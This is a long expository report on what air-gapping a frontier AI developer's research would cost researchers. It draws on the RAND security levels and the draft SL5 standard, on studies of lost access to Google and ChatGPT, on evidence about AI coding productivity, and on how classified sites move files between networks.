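# Researcher productivity and organizational costs of working inside isolated compute environments

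## What an isolated research environment is and how it changes a working day

An isolated research environment is a computer network with no connection to the outside world, which people can use only from guarded rooms. Engineers call this separation an air gap. People on the network can still share files, exchange messages and run large computations, but they cannot open a web page, and nobody can log in from elsewhere. Governments have done secret work this way for decades. More recently, security specialists have begun to plan similar environments for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

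The purpose of isolation is to prevent theft, above all by foreign intelligence services. One target is a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy would cost a thief less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief could also remove the developer's safety training, as Thiergart noted in her talk *Security* (2025).

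The other target is algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to make a language model more useful. A spy who had obtained this method before publication could have used it to improve every model trained afterwards, though it would not have provided a working model. Between 2012 and 2023, such techniques together halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

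Weights and insights differ most in size. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, and a developer can keep them on a few guarded servers, but an insight may fit into a few sentences. Experts at RAND's workshop said that the idea behind the transformer, the design used in today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A company can therefore protect its weights without changing much for most of its staff, but to protect insights it has to restrict the people who know them.

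Some insiders steal AI trade secrets. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of taking thousands of pages of them for the benefit of China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, as Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). But isolation has no effect on companies that copy a model's abilities by sending millions of questions to its public version and training on the answers, because they use the customer product and never touch the research network. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe this practice in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

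### RAND's five security levels

The usual benchmark for protection comes from RAND, a US research organization. For a 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, and described a separate system that should stop each class.

- SL1 should stop amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers and people who attack at random.
- SL2 should stop most opportunistic professionals. The model attacker is one skilled person with several weeks and $10,000.
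- SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders: ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, or a disgruntled senior researcher who already has access.
- SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, of the sort that the top countries can mount more than 100 times a year.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, equate such an operation with 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

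Developers are still some way short of SL5, the top of this scale. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. Nevo later wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier systems and defend them against a determined state. In *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (December 2026), Faisal relayed a Financial Times report that put both companies at or just below level 3. Frontier developers' accounts therefore can't yet show what SL5 costs, so any estimate has to rely on the written rules and on other workplaces.

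The 2024 security levels apply to model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, with help from 20 experts, extended them to insights. They describe what each level would require but don't say whether a company should adopt it. A developer might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. Each level keeps the rules of the one before it. Levels 1 and 2 amount to good ordinary security. Staff begin to notice the rules at level 3, which bans the use of personal devices for AI research and prohibits nearly all USB drives. Levels 4 and 5 change how the organization works.

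| | Added at level 4 | Added at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Air gap around production systems that run highly sensitive insights; no Wi-Fi in the buildings | Complete isolation of the most protected insights from the outside world |
| AI code assistants | None that send code to an outside vendor | No further rule |
| Remote work | Only from a few approved, fixed offices | None on anything that involves insights |
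| Travel | Restrictions and advance approval, especially for high-risk destinations | Security review and senior approval; outright bans for some roles or places |
| Staff | Surveillance for insider risk; duty to report relationships that could expose a person to pressure | Clearance under a single country's system, or an equivalent check |
| Private life | Review of publications and guidance on social media | Possibly living quarters on or next to the site |
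| Rooms | No personal electronics in secure areas; searches on the way out | Construction to US government standards for secret material |

The rule on code assistants bars tools hosted elsewhere, so a developer can still run its own model on its own machines inside the air gap. The approved offices at level 4 have to meet physical and monitoring standards, which rules out hotels and shared workspaces. A security clearance is a government's decision, after an investigation, that a person may receive secret information. Level 5 would also end routine sharing with foreign nationals, a heavy condition for a field that hires worldwide. Living quarters appear only as something a company might require.

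The room standard is that of a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building that meets US government construction rules for handling secret material.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security and productivity to conflict more sharply over insights than over weights, because ideas pass through conversations and documents all day. Their experts disagreed about whether the protection from some measures was worth the harm to productivity and culture. Those who wanted strong security did not generally deny that the harm would be large, and those who stressed the harm did not generally deny the need for security. Experts who agreed on little else at these levels therefore shared an expectation of large harm, though this does not show how large it would be.

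### The draft SL5 standard

The most detailed plan for an isolated network at a frontier developer is the draft that the SL5 Task Force published in March 2026. The task force is a non-profit group that Thiergart helps lead, and its technical members include security engineers from frontier developers. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. This first version mainly covers what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware.

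The plan puts one network inside another. The outer one, the SL5 Network, carries model development, training and the company's internal use of its models. It has no external connections, but it may join several sites through encrypted links, each with at least two encryption devices from different suppliers. The draft lists San Francisco as a possible office location, so an air gap does not require everyone to work in one remote compound. City offices would address Thiergart's warning in her 2025 talk that frontier engineers do not want to move to the desert to live beside a data center.

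The Weight Enclaves are the most restricted part of this network, and systems inside them have direct access to the weights. Each enclave occupies a single facility. Hardware limits how fast data can leave it, so that even a thief who defeats every other defense would need too long to copy the model. The draft sets no figure for this limit, but at one megabyte per second, for example, a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days to copy out. The limit also slows legitimate work. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, though some researchers would want to read that reasoning. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may program there interactively. The wider network has looser rules and allows quick experiments with code that no human has fully reviewed.

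Every machine and terminal on the SL5 Network is in what the draft calls a Red Zone, a hardened area modeled on a SCIF. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken, soundproofed shell with shielding against radio signals. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. All equipment is connected by cable, and wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing are prohibited. People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, which stops anyone from following a colleague in.

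Unlike a government SCIF, the room described in the draft is certified by the company's own security chief, and the company's own vetting replaces a government clearance. The draft lists as an open question whether self-certification provides much real assurance.

Staff fall into five sensitivity tiers. Only people in the top tier may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else needs a continuous escort from the top tier and leaves a log of what they did. The draft describes the top tier as one for custodians of the weights, which suggests a small group, but every terminal on the network is in a Red Zone. Taken literally, the rule means that most researchers would need an escort whenever they worked at a terminal. A developer would have to vet much of its research staff to the highest tier or pay top-tier staff to escort the rest. The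 authors expect to revise the draft considerably, and this rule seems likely to be revised early.

### Three designs and their costs

Talk of an air-gapped AI lab can refer to three different designs, and their costs are far apart.

A developer can isolate only the weights. RAND described this arrangement in 2024 for SL5, where the weights sit on a completely isolated network, apart from the copies that serve customers. Most researchers keep their connected laptops and send requests to the model through a narrow, checked interface. Nevo proposes the same split, with vetted interfaces for most uses and air-gapped access for the most flexible ones. The burden falls on staff who must handle the weights directly, including the engineers who train the model and the researchers who study its internal computations. Hiring would change little for everyone else. RAND's experts disagreed about how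 small the group with direct access has to be. Some insisted on cutting it to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about whether limiting outbound data would badly harm legitimate work.

Isolating the research network is a much larger step. Code, experiments, internal documents and technical discussion all move behind the air gap, which changes every researcher's working day. Researchers lose access to the web and outside AI models at their desks, wait for checks when they need a file from outside, and have to work in an approved building. They still go home in the evening, and their private lives are not restricted. The draft SL5 standard mostly describes this kind of isolation, with isolated weights at its center.

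Isolating the people extends the rules to their lives outside work, through measures such as travel limits, duties to report relationships, and on-site housing, all of which appear in RAND's level 5 for insights. Requiring clearance under one country's system also belongs in this category, because it excludes part of the workforce entirely. These measures slow experiments only indirectly, but they limit whom a company can hire, how long those people stay, and how much they hear from scientists elsewhere.

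An air gap does not require this last set of rules. The draft SL5 standard includes some of them, such as reports of foreign contacts and notice of travel for the higher tiers, but it does not require staff to live on site. A cost estimate will be far too high if it assumes that protecting weights requires life in a closed wartime town, and far too low if it assumes that a locked server room would also protect insights.

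### One day on two networks

A hypothetical researcher who works on making training more efficient suspects that a different schedule for one training setting would save computing time, and she wants to test it on small models. Her timetable is also invented. The isolated version of her day follows the draft SL5 standard, because no frontier developer is known to do its research this way yet. According to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, the task force is still building mock SL5 data centers with developers.

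On a connected network, a researcher opens her laptop at home at half past seven and sees that a run failed at eleven the night before. She corrects the setting and restarts it. On the train she reads a new paper on her phone and forwards it to a colleague, who replies that his team had the same failure last month and explains how they fixed it. At her desk she asks another company's AI coding agent to write the variant. The agent looks up documentation on the web, downloads a missing software package and has the code working within the hour. She starts eight small runs and joins a video call with colleagues in London. The first results arrive by lunch. Based on them, she starts a second batch in the afternoon and checks it from home after dinner.

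On the isolated network, she learns that the run failed only after she gets to the building. She leaves her phone and watch outside, passes through the double doors and waits for an escort because she does not hold the top tier of access. She sits down at a wired terminal in a windowless room at half past nine. By then the run has been down for ten and a half hours, two hours longer than on the connected day.

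A researcher who read a new paper on the train can bring in what she remembers of it, but the paper's code must first go to a staging area, where automated tools screen it for hidden attacks and pass doubtful cases to a human reviewer. Any software package she is missing takes the same route. Security staff call this kind of checked movement between networks a cross-domain transfer, and on some days she will need several.

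She still has an AI assistant. The draft allows a developer's own models to write and run experiments inside the network, and her employer's best model may be as good as any on the market. But the assistant cannot search the web, and she cannot switch to a competitor's model if it is better.

Once the code is ready, her eight runs start about as quickly as before, because they use small models outside the Weight Enclaves. A test on the company's most protected model would have to wait until her code had passed testing and signing. Each of these delays adds to her iteration time, the time from having an idea for an experiment to having the result she needs to choose the next one. Today she gets her first results at four instead of lunchtime. She starts the second batch before leaving and will see the results tomorrow.

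Other losses are harder to measure in hours. She writes to the London team over the isolated network because the room has no cameras or microphones. The colleague who knew how to fix the failure may work behind an internal barrier. Many secret programs practice compartmentalization, which means each person learns only what their own task requires, and under such a rule he might never hear about her problem. Under Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' level 5, she also would not be allowed to discuss it with a teammate on the walk to the station.

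Five separate problems have set her back since breakfast: no access to the web or outside models, checks on files, waiting, having to be on site, and a lack of communication between teams. These problems need different remedies. For example, a copy of common software packages inside the network would have saved her most of the morning but wouldn't have helped with the evening.

Her employer also has hiring and retention problems that don't show up in anyone's working day. It had to vet her before she could start, and some of the people it wanted for the job could not have passed the vetting or would not have waited for it. A rival that lets its staff work from home can try to hire her at any time.

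The comparison also assumes that a person runs the experiments. But when Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft, they mainly had in mind a developer close to fully automated AI research, in which AI systems propose, code, run and interpret experiments with little human help. Such a system works inside the air gap all night, so it could have restarted the failed run at a minute past eleven.

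## Working without the internet and outside AI assistants

A machine learning project relies on the internet at nearly every stage, but an air gap disrupts some of these uses more than others. Software packages and datasets are files, so copies inside the network work as well as the originals. Web search is harder to copy because people use it for questions they did not anticipate. The table follows a typical project from the first idea to the finished result.

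| Stage | What researchers get from outside | Can a local copy replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an idea | Papers, talks, blog posts, social media | Partly. Papers copy well but arrive late, and most informal discussion never arrives |
| Learning the background | Encyclopedias, textbooks, programming manuals | Almost fully for the popular ones |
| Writing the code | Software packages, public code | Fully, if someone has already copied the right version |
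| Assembling models and data | Public models and datasets | Fully, after a large transfer |
| Running and recording experiments | Hosted experiment trackers and code storage | Fully, with versions that run on the company's own servers |
| Fixing errors | Web search, question-and-answer sites, the authors of a package | Partly. Old answers copy well, but nobody outside can answer a new question |
| Talking it over | Chat and email | Fully among colleagues on the network, not at all with outsiders |
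| Comparing the result | Rival companies' models | Not at all, unless the rival publishes the weights |
| Getting help at any stage | AI assistants | Fully for the company's own, not at all for most others |

Software packages probably cause the most daily friction. Most machine learning researchers write in Python, and a typical program loads dozens of packages, each of which needs particular versions of several others. A company can copy much of the public collection in advance, but packages change every day, and the code for a new method often needs a version that came out last week. Someone has to keep the copy current, and every update has to pass the checks on incoming files.

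Public models and datasets are much larger but change less, and a frontier developer already keeps its training data on its own machines. Experiment trackers, which record the settings and results of each run, are also a small problem. Many teams pay for a web-hosted tracker, but suppliers such as Weights & Biases also sell a version that runs on the customer's own servers. Most of the expense and irritation of switching comes during the move, which takes some weeks.

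A company can also put internet-connected computers in a separate room, where a researcher can read a new paper and return with what she remembers. Relying on memory works for an idea but works badly for something like forty lines of error messages.

One programmer has tested some of these substitutes by living without an internet connection at home for more than three years. English Wikipedia with its images takes up about 90 gigabytes, and free programs store the manuals of the main programming languages. The worst gap is in documentation for less common packages, which often has no downloadable version, or has one without a decent search function. The Wikipedia copy is also hard to search without roughly knowing an article's title. The programmer once tried to recall the name of John Rabe, a German who saved many Chinese civilians from Japanese troops in the 1930s, and could not find it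 in the offline encyclopedia, but a small language model supplied it.

Being offline also cut the programmer's aimless browsing from at least four and a half hours a day to about one. Most people probably waste less time than that at work, so they would gain less. The programmer also has a connection at the office and a library ten minutes away, so the experiment was less restrictive than an air gap. Even so, the programmer thinks software engineering behind an air gap would probably be reasonable if the network had a competent coding model.

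### Blocked access in China and Italy

Better evidence comes from occasions when many people lost an online service at once. Economists can compare how those people's work changed with how work changed over the same period for similar people elsewhere who kept the service. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that both groups share.

Google withdrew its search service from mainland China in 2010 after a dispute with the government over censorship. Google had about 40 percent of the Chinese search market, and researchers relied on it for foreign material. Its main competitor, Baidu, stayed available but ranked Chinese-language pages higher. Hussinger and Palladini, in *Information accessibility and knowledge creation*, compared 1,141 economists at mainland universities with 1,004 in Hong Kong and Taiwan between 2007 and 2017. After the withdrawal, the mainland economists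 published about 28 percent less than the comparison would predict, with credit for joint papers split among the co-authors. Citations to their work fell by about 30 percent. Since most of them already published little, the loss came to roughly 0.08 of a paper per person per year.

Publications fell by 39.5 percent among the quarter of researchers whose earlier work was cited most, and by 20 percent among the quarter cited least. Publications by economists with foreign co-authors also fell by only about 20 percent, presumably because their co-authors could tell them what was going on abroad. Working at an elite university made no difference to the size of the decline.

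There are reasons to doubt the size of this effect. It appeared within a year, although many economics journals take longer than that to accept a paper. Hussinger and Palladini think much of the early drop was a delay in papers already under review, whose authors needed more sources for their last revisions. That would fit with the effect fading later, but something else may also have changed at mainland universities around 2010. The sample is also narrow, because Hussinger and Palladini excluded more than 39,000 authors who had not published both before and after the withdrawal.

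*Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in companies, but without the recovery. The amount and quality of innovation fell substantially at Chinese firms that relied on foreign knowledge. Firms with few other sources of foreign information suffered more, and the affected firms cited fewer foreign patents.

In June 2014 China blocked Google's remaining services. Zheng and Wang (2020), in *Shadow of the Great Firewall*, matched US patent filings by inventors in China with similar inventions from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore. After the block, inventors in China drew on knowledge closer to what they already knew, and their inventions had less economic value. The technical literature was still online, so they had lost only a good way to search it. A company that copies millions of documents into its isolated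 network and gives staff a poor search tool could create the same problem.

Isolated researchers may miss useful ideas from other fields. A company that counted only hours lost to the air gap would leave out this loss, because it causes no delay that would show up on a timesheet.

The 28 percent figure is still not a good estimate for an AI company. The Chinese researchers lost one search engine and kept most of the internet, a smaller loss than a full air gap. But they had no warning and no employer with billions of dollars to build a replacement.

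The other natural experiment began on April 1, 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The block lasted until late April. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, measured its effect with public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They reported that Italian programmers' output, measured by finished software releases, fell by about 50 percent for two business days and then recovered. Only about 2.4 percent of the programmers in the affected group published a release on a given day, and broader measures of output showed no clear change.

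Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain and reached a different result. Experienced programmers in Italy showed no general fall in output and only a small one on routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to record any output over the first two business days without ChatGPT, and the quality of their work rose. One likely reason is that ChatGPT in 2023 made mistakes that beginners were slow to find.

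*Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that the same ban immediately reduced productivity by 8.7 percent, so studies of the Italian ban disagree on whether it did harm. The true loss was probably larger than 8.7 percent, because some Italians kept using ChatGPT through software that hid their location. Programmers in Italy also still had GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, as well as Claude and Google's Bard. AI assistants have improved so much since 2023 that the ban can't show how much losing them would reduce productivity now.

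### What AI assistance is worth to programmers

In 2025 it was still unclear whether AI made experienced programmers faster. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 16 programmers and 246 real tasks on large open-source projects that the programmers had known for five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, but the programmers believed afterward that it had saved them 20 percent of their time.

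That trial is now mainly of historical interest. Most participants used models from early 2025, accepted fewer than 44 percent of the suggestions and often had to clean up the code they did accept. The trial also did not test working offline, because the programmers could use search engines even when they could not use AI.

METR, the research group that ran the trial, started a new one in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI cut task times by 18 percent for ten people from the original trial and by 4 percent for the new recruits. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR considers them unreliable and probably too low, because it had trouble finding people who would work without AI. One participant compared doing so to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they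 held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI, and another participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was off limits.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may explain some of the programmers' reluctance. But they chose their own tasks and had to give up AI on only half of them, whereas an isolated company without good AI would be asking its staff to give it up on every task.

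The pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found signs that the missing tasks mattered. TFD estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall but 12 percent on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to save a lot of time, which are the tasks they were most likely to keep out of the trial.

The best recent evidence comes from a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's programmers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per active programmer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, so the researchers also compared each programmer with others in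 the same month whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%.

Output rose by about 12 percent when a programmer started using AI, but most of the gain came gradually, as the person used it more. The gain was much larger in newer parts of the code than in older ones. It also strained code review. The load on each reviewer doubled, and the share of changes that a human looked at fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share of changes that programmers later reversed did not rise.

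The 1.46 figure is uncertain because the programmers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it. Two stricter statistical methods gave gains of only about 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. A pull request is also only a unit of activity, and it may not be worth much.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including researchers, engineers and academics, between February and April 2026. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. They thought it made them three times as fast, partly because they now did quick tasks they would not have bothered with before. The median respondent would give up 29 percent of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR is wary of these answers because people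 in its 2025 trial misjudged AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know that result well, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

An isolated company needs to know how much output a programmer loses when AI is taken away. If AI multiplies output by 1.46 and the programmer returns to the old level without it, the loss is a little under a third. The、lowest estimate from He and colleagues' study implies a loss of about 12 percent, and the highest answer in METR's survey implies a loss of half. The true loss could also be larger than the original gain, because people who have relied on AI for a year may be out of practice at working without it.

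A loss of about a third therefore seems a fair central guess for programming in early 2026, with a wide margin on either side. The loss is probably larger now, because this evidence predates Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, and later models. It may be smaller for research as a whole, since writing code faster does not make a training run finish sooner.

### Running a model inside the air gap

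An organization can avoid most of this loss by running its own AI inside the isolated network. In *Securing Intelligence*, an MIT Lincoln Laboratory report, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) recommend this for defense, research laboratories and critical infrastructure, mainly to keep organizations from sending secrets to outside AI companies. But an ordinary isolated organization can use only the models it can obtain and install, and it has to buy the hardware to run them.

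A frontier developer is in a much better position. It owns the weights of one of the world's best models, has the computers to run it, and can give staff new versions before the public gets them. By the end of the study, programmers at the company He and colleagues studied had largely settled on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If Anthropic moved its research behind an air gap, its staff could keep using it. For such a company, losing access to outside AI is very different from losing all AI, and the estimate of a third applies only to losing all AI.

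The company does lose access to its rivals' models, and recent events suggest that staff would miss them. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service. Crouse (2025) reported in *Claude API Controversy* that, according to an Anthropic spokesperson, OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code. OpenAI said that it had used the access for standard benchmarking and safety improvements. An isolated research team could not benchmark rivals' models from its own network either, though colleagues on a connected network could do so and send in the results.

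xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lost Claude in January 2026. According to Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI's access to its models for coding*, cofounder Tony Wu told his team to expect "a hit on productivity" but added that this would push xAI to build its own coding products. xAI had capable models of its own at the time, and its programmers had still been choosing a competitor's.

Google, by contrast, had generally required its engineers to use its own model, Gemini, but in September 2026 it gave all of them access to Claude, with a quota for each user. Its AI research unit, DeepMind, already had access. IT之家's *谷歌调整内部政策，允许全体工程师使用Anthropic Claude* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider story, reported that Gemini still trailed in coding and that this had frustrated some staff. Google presumably paid for a competitor's model because it expected the tool to make a difference to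 its engineers' work.

When researchers can use only their own company's model, the loss depends on how far that model is behind the best one, so it is small at the leading company and larger at one in third place. This loss is hard to measure. One research team tried to separate the effects of three successive model releases but could not, because an invented release date produced as large an effect as the real ones. The loss is probably much smaller than that from having no AI, since a model that is slightly behind can still do most of the same work.

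Companies with internet access cannot count on rival models either. OpenAI and xAI lost access to Claude, though not because of an air gap. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its two newest models from all users. A careful company would want a good internal substitute even if it were not isolated, so only part of the cost of building one should be attributed to isolation.

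Without the live web, an internal model is also limited to its training data and the documents the company has copied in, so it lacks the same recent material as the researcher, such as last week's package update or yesterday's paper. This matters more as assistants do more of the reading, because a coding agent on a connected network searches for documentation many times during one task. A good, frequently updated internal search index would fix much of this. It would also help with the narrow searching that Zheng and Wang found in China, since a language model can suggest an idea from a distant field to someone who does not know what to search for.

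Hosted tools are a more tedious problem. Cursor, for example, is a code editor with built-in AI that runs partly on its supplier's servers. An isolated company would have to persuade the supplier to install everything inside the company's network, or build an equivalent. One such deal is manageable, but if staff depend on ten or twenty small products, each with its own contract, servers and updates, some will not be worth the effort and staff will have to do without them.

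### Replacing outside services one at a time

A company that disconnects suddenly would discover all these dependencies at once. In his post *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* (chief information security officer), Yonatan Cale, who worked for about six years as a software developer on an air-gapped network, suggests finding them earlier. With employees' consent, the company would record which web domains they use at work. Someone would then find a substitute for each domain, let people try it, and improve it while the original is still available. The company could download Wikipedia, for example. For social media, it could buy some employees a separate personal computer and see whether they like the arrangement.

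Cale would treat other parts of the move the same way. Workers can lay extra network cables years before anyone uses them. The security team can build a rough prototype of a safer way to access the model weights and ask engineers to try it. When the engineers complain that it is too slow, they go back to the old way while the team improves it. If the company waits until the threat is urgent, the engineers will have to live with whatever the team can build quickly.

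The plan is cheap, and most of the work would be useful even if the company never disconnected. But a list of domains shows how often people use a site, not how much they need it. A researcher may visit a news site twenty times a day without needing it, while one visit to an obscure documentation page saves her an afternoon. Much of the traffic now also comes from AI agents, whose needs may differ from their users'.

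A company could learn more by temporarily switching services off. METR suggests a version of this for its own surveys, asking people how much they would need to be paid to give up AI for a month and then actually taking it away from a randomly chosen subset. A frontier developer could remove only the outside tools and keep its own model running. After a month, it would have a direct estimate of what its staff lose without the web and rival models, which studies of other groups, such as Chinese economists or Italian programmers, cannot provide.

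## Moving code and results between connected and isolated networks

Organizations with secret work often split it between two networks. Programmers write and test code on a connected network, the low side, then move it to an isolated one, the high side, and run it on the secret data. On the low side they have the web, current tools and colleagues without security clearances. Cyber Defense Magazine describes a typical arrangement in which programmers, designers and project managers build the first version on the low side. Converting that work for the classified network reliably every time is the hard part, according to Route Fifty's *Mind the development talent gap* (2021).

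Splitting work between the low side and the high side works best when only the data is secret. A program that simulates a weapon may be harmless until someone enters the weapon's real dimensions, so people without clearances can write much of it. At a frontier developer, the code often contains the algorithmic insight, so low-side programming suits only a company that isolates just its model weights. A company that isolates its whole research network would do most of its programming on the high side, but its researchers would still face much of the same work whenever they sent code from there into a Weight Enclave.

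### One change up and one result down

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, runs both open and classified computers and publishes its instructions for moving files between them. Suppose a physicist there has corrected a simulation program on the open network and tested it with unclassified data. She packs the changed files into one archive because the transfer service cannot handle folders. Packing also preserves the file names, since the service replaces hyphens and spaces with underscores. Without the archive, "run-small.py" would arrive as "run_small.py", and a script that looked for the old name would fail.

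She then puts the archive in a folder on the transfer server, which sends it over a link built to carry data in only one direction. It typically arrives within 10 to 15 minutes, but she gets no message when it does. She logs in on the classified side with a separate account, finds the archive, unpacks it and installs the change. No one has to approve the file. A coordinator signed a form once, when she opened her transfer account, and the laboratory leaves it to her to guard against viruses. Apart from the short wait, the whole process takes a few minutes of her attention.

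Sending a page of results back down is much more work. The laboratory prohibits most users from sending anything down. The rest need approval from a division or department head, and must specify which kinds of file they will send and renew the permission every year. The ordinary route accepts only text, and pictures go through a special process.

The physicist puts her page of results in a folder on the classified network and tells a reviewer from her group's assigned pool that it is there. The two usually discuss what the file contains first. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory instructs the first reviewer to read the file and then have a second reviewer confirm the decision. If both agree that it contains nothing classified, staff send it to the open network by tape, which takes another one to two hours. If they reject it, the system deletes it. She learns the outcome by asking the reviewer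 or checking a log. Even if the page passes, she can't publish it without a separate review for release outside the laboratory.

The one to two hours cover only the tape. Two qualified people must review the files first, and how long that takes depends on when they are free. Reviewers need the Energy Department's Q clearance, which few newcomers have, and nobody may approve their own files, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *File Interchange Service (FIS) Derivative Classifier (DC) Pool Change* (2022). A group without reviewers cannot send any files. When the laboratory rebuilt its reviewer pools, each directorate regained downward transfers only as it filled its own pool, according to the laboratory's *File Interchange Service (FIS) Manual*.

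Many military sites have had no such service and have moved files by hand. An engineer burns the files to a disc on one network, carries it to the other and loads them. In a US Army engineering report, *Strategies for Transporting Data Between Classified and Unclassified Networks*, Arnold (2016) called this slow and prone to error but often the standard method. Paperwork adds to the time. To copy files from the military's secret network to removable media, a Pentagon employee has to fill in a Washington Headquarters Services form with a written justification and get two further approvals. In the procedure described in Electronic Design, a subject expert attests that the files contain nothing classified, and only specially authorized staff may make the transfer. Two people have to stay with a classified disc until they lock it in a safe or destroy it in front of witnesses.

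### Two of everything

People who work on both connected and isolated networks need two machines, two accounts and two sets of tools. Intelligence Community News' *The Software Factory Is Dead, Long Live the Software Factory* describes programmers who switch between them all day, transfers that take hours or days, and employees whose main job is to move data between networks. It is an opinion piece that argues for managing programming tools centrally, so its author has a reason to emphasize these problems.

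Military engineers give similar accounts, though. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs shared networks for the US military, kept much of its command software on the secret network, but the Defense Department had no common set of tools for building software there. One of the agency's engineers told a conference that they had decided to build one, according to AFCEA, a military technology association. Brian Viola, who led the Air Force's shared software program, Platform One, told AFCEA that weapons programs at the secret and top secret levels were "having to do all these moves themselves." Each program therefore did much of the same work separately.

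Copies of a program kept on both networks also diverge. Suppose an engineer fixes a fault on the high side because a run is waiting. Moving the fix to the low side requires a review, so she may decide to retype it there instead. If she forgets, the next version from the low side will reintroduce the fault.

Faults that appear only on the high side probably waste the most time. The error message may contain secret data, so an engineer cannot email it to the low-side colleague who wrote the code. *How do we work in classified environments?* describes two ways that MapuSoft, a small software supplier, handles this. When customers run its tools on classified code and errors appear, its engineers build similar examples on an unclassified system and fix those. MapuSoft also sends cleared staff to the customer's site to work through the first errors. Both methods take more work than reading the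 original message, and a recreated example may leave out whatever caused the fault.

Civilian researchers have the same difficulty when they cannot see the data they are working on. MORF, for example, runs researchers' code on protected data and returns only common performance measures, such as accuracy. *ReLEAF* (2026), citing Baker and Hutt, reports that MORF's users struggle to plan their analyses and deal with errors. A Weight Enclave, where nobody may program interactively, could put AI researchers in a similar position. They could not pause a failing program to inspect it, so they would have to guess at the cause, change the code outside the enclave, and get it tested and signed again.

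### Reviewers and queues

The best figures on reviewers come from secure research data services. Statistics offices and health services let approved researchers analyze confidential records inside a closed system, and staff check the results before they leave in case a table reveals something about an individual. The US Census Bureau does this at its research data centers, but the measured times here come from British services and exclude travel to a secure site.

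OpenSAFELY (2023), a platform for research on health records, received 447 requests to release results between July 2021 and October 2022. It answered 49 percent of them within two days and 91 percent within seven. Reviewers logged their time on 75 of the requests, of which about 55 percent took less than 10 minutes and about 95 percent took less than 30.

So nearly all of the delay was waiting, and a researcher might wait two days for a ten-minute review. The total workload was also small. By late 2022 the service was getting more than 40 requests a month, and 40 requests at 20 minutes each would take one reviewer about 13 hours. But the reviewers had other work, and a researcher can avoid a wait only if someone is available on the day the request arrives. The figures also cover only the time to the first reply. If a reviewer asks for changes, the researcher has to resubmit the results and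 wait again.

The UK's Office for National Statistics runs a larger service. DARE UK's *SOAR* reports that it has more than 800 projects and potentially more than 5,000 researchers, and that two people independently check every output by hand. OpenSAFELY gives the office's turnaround time as five days.

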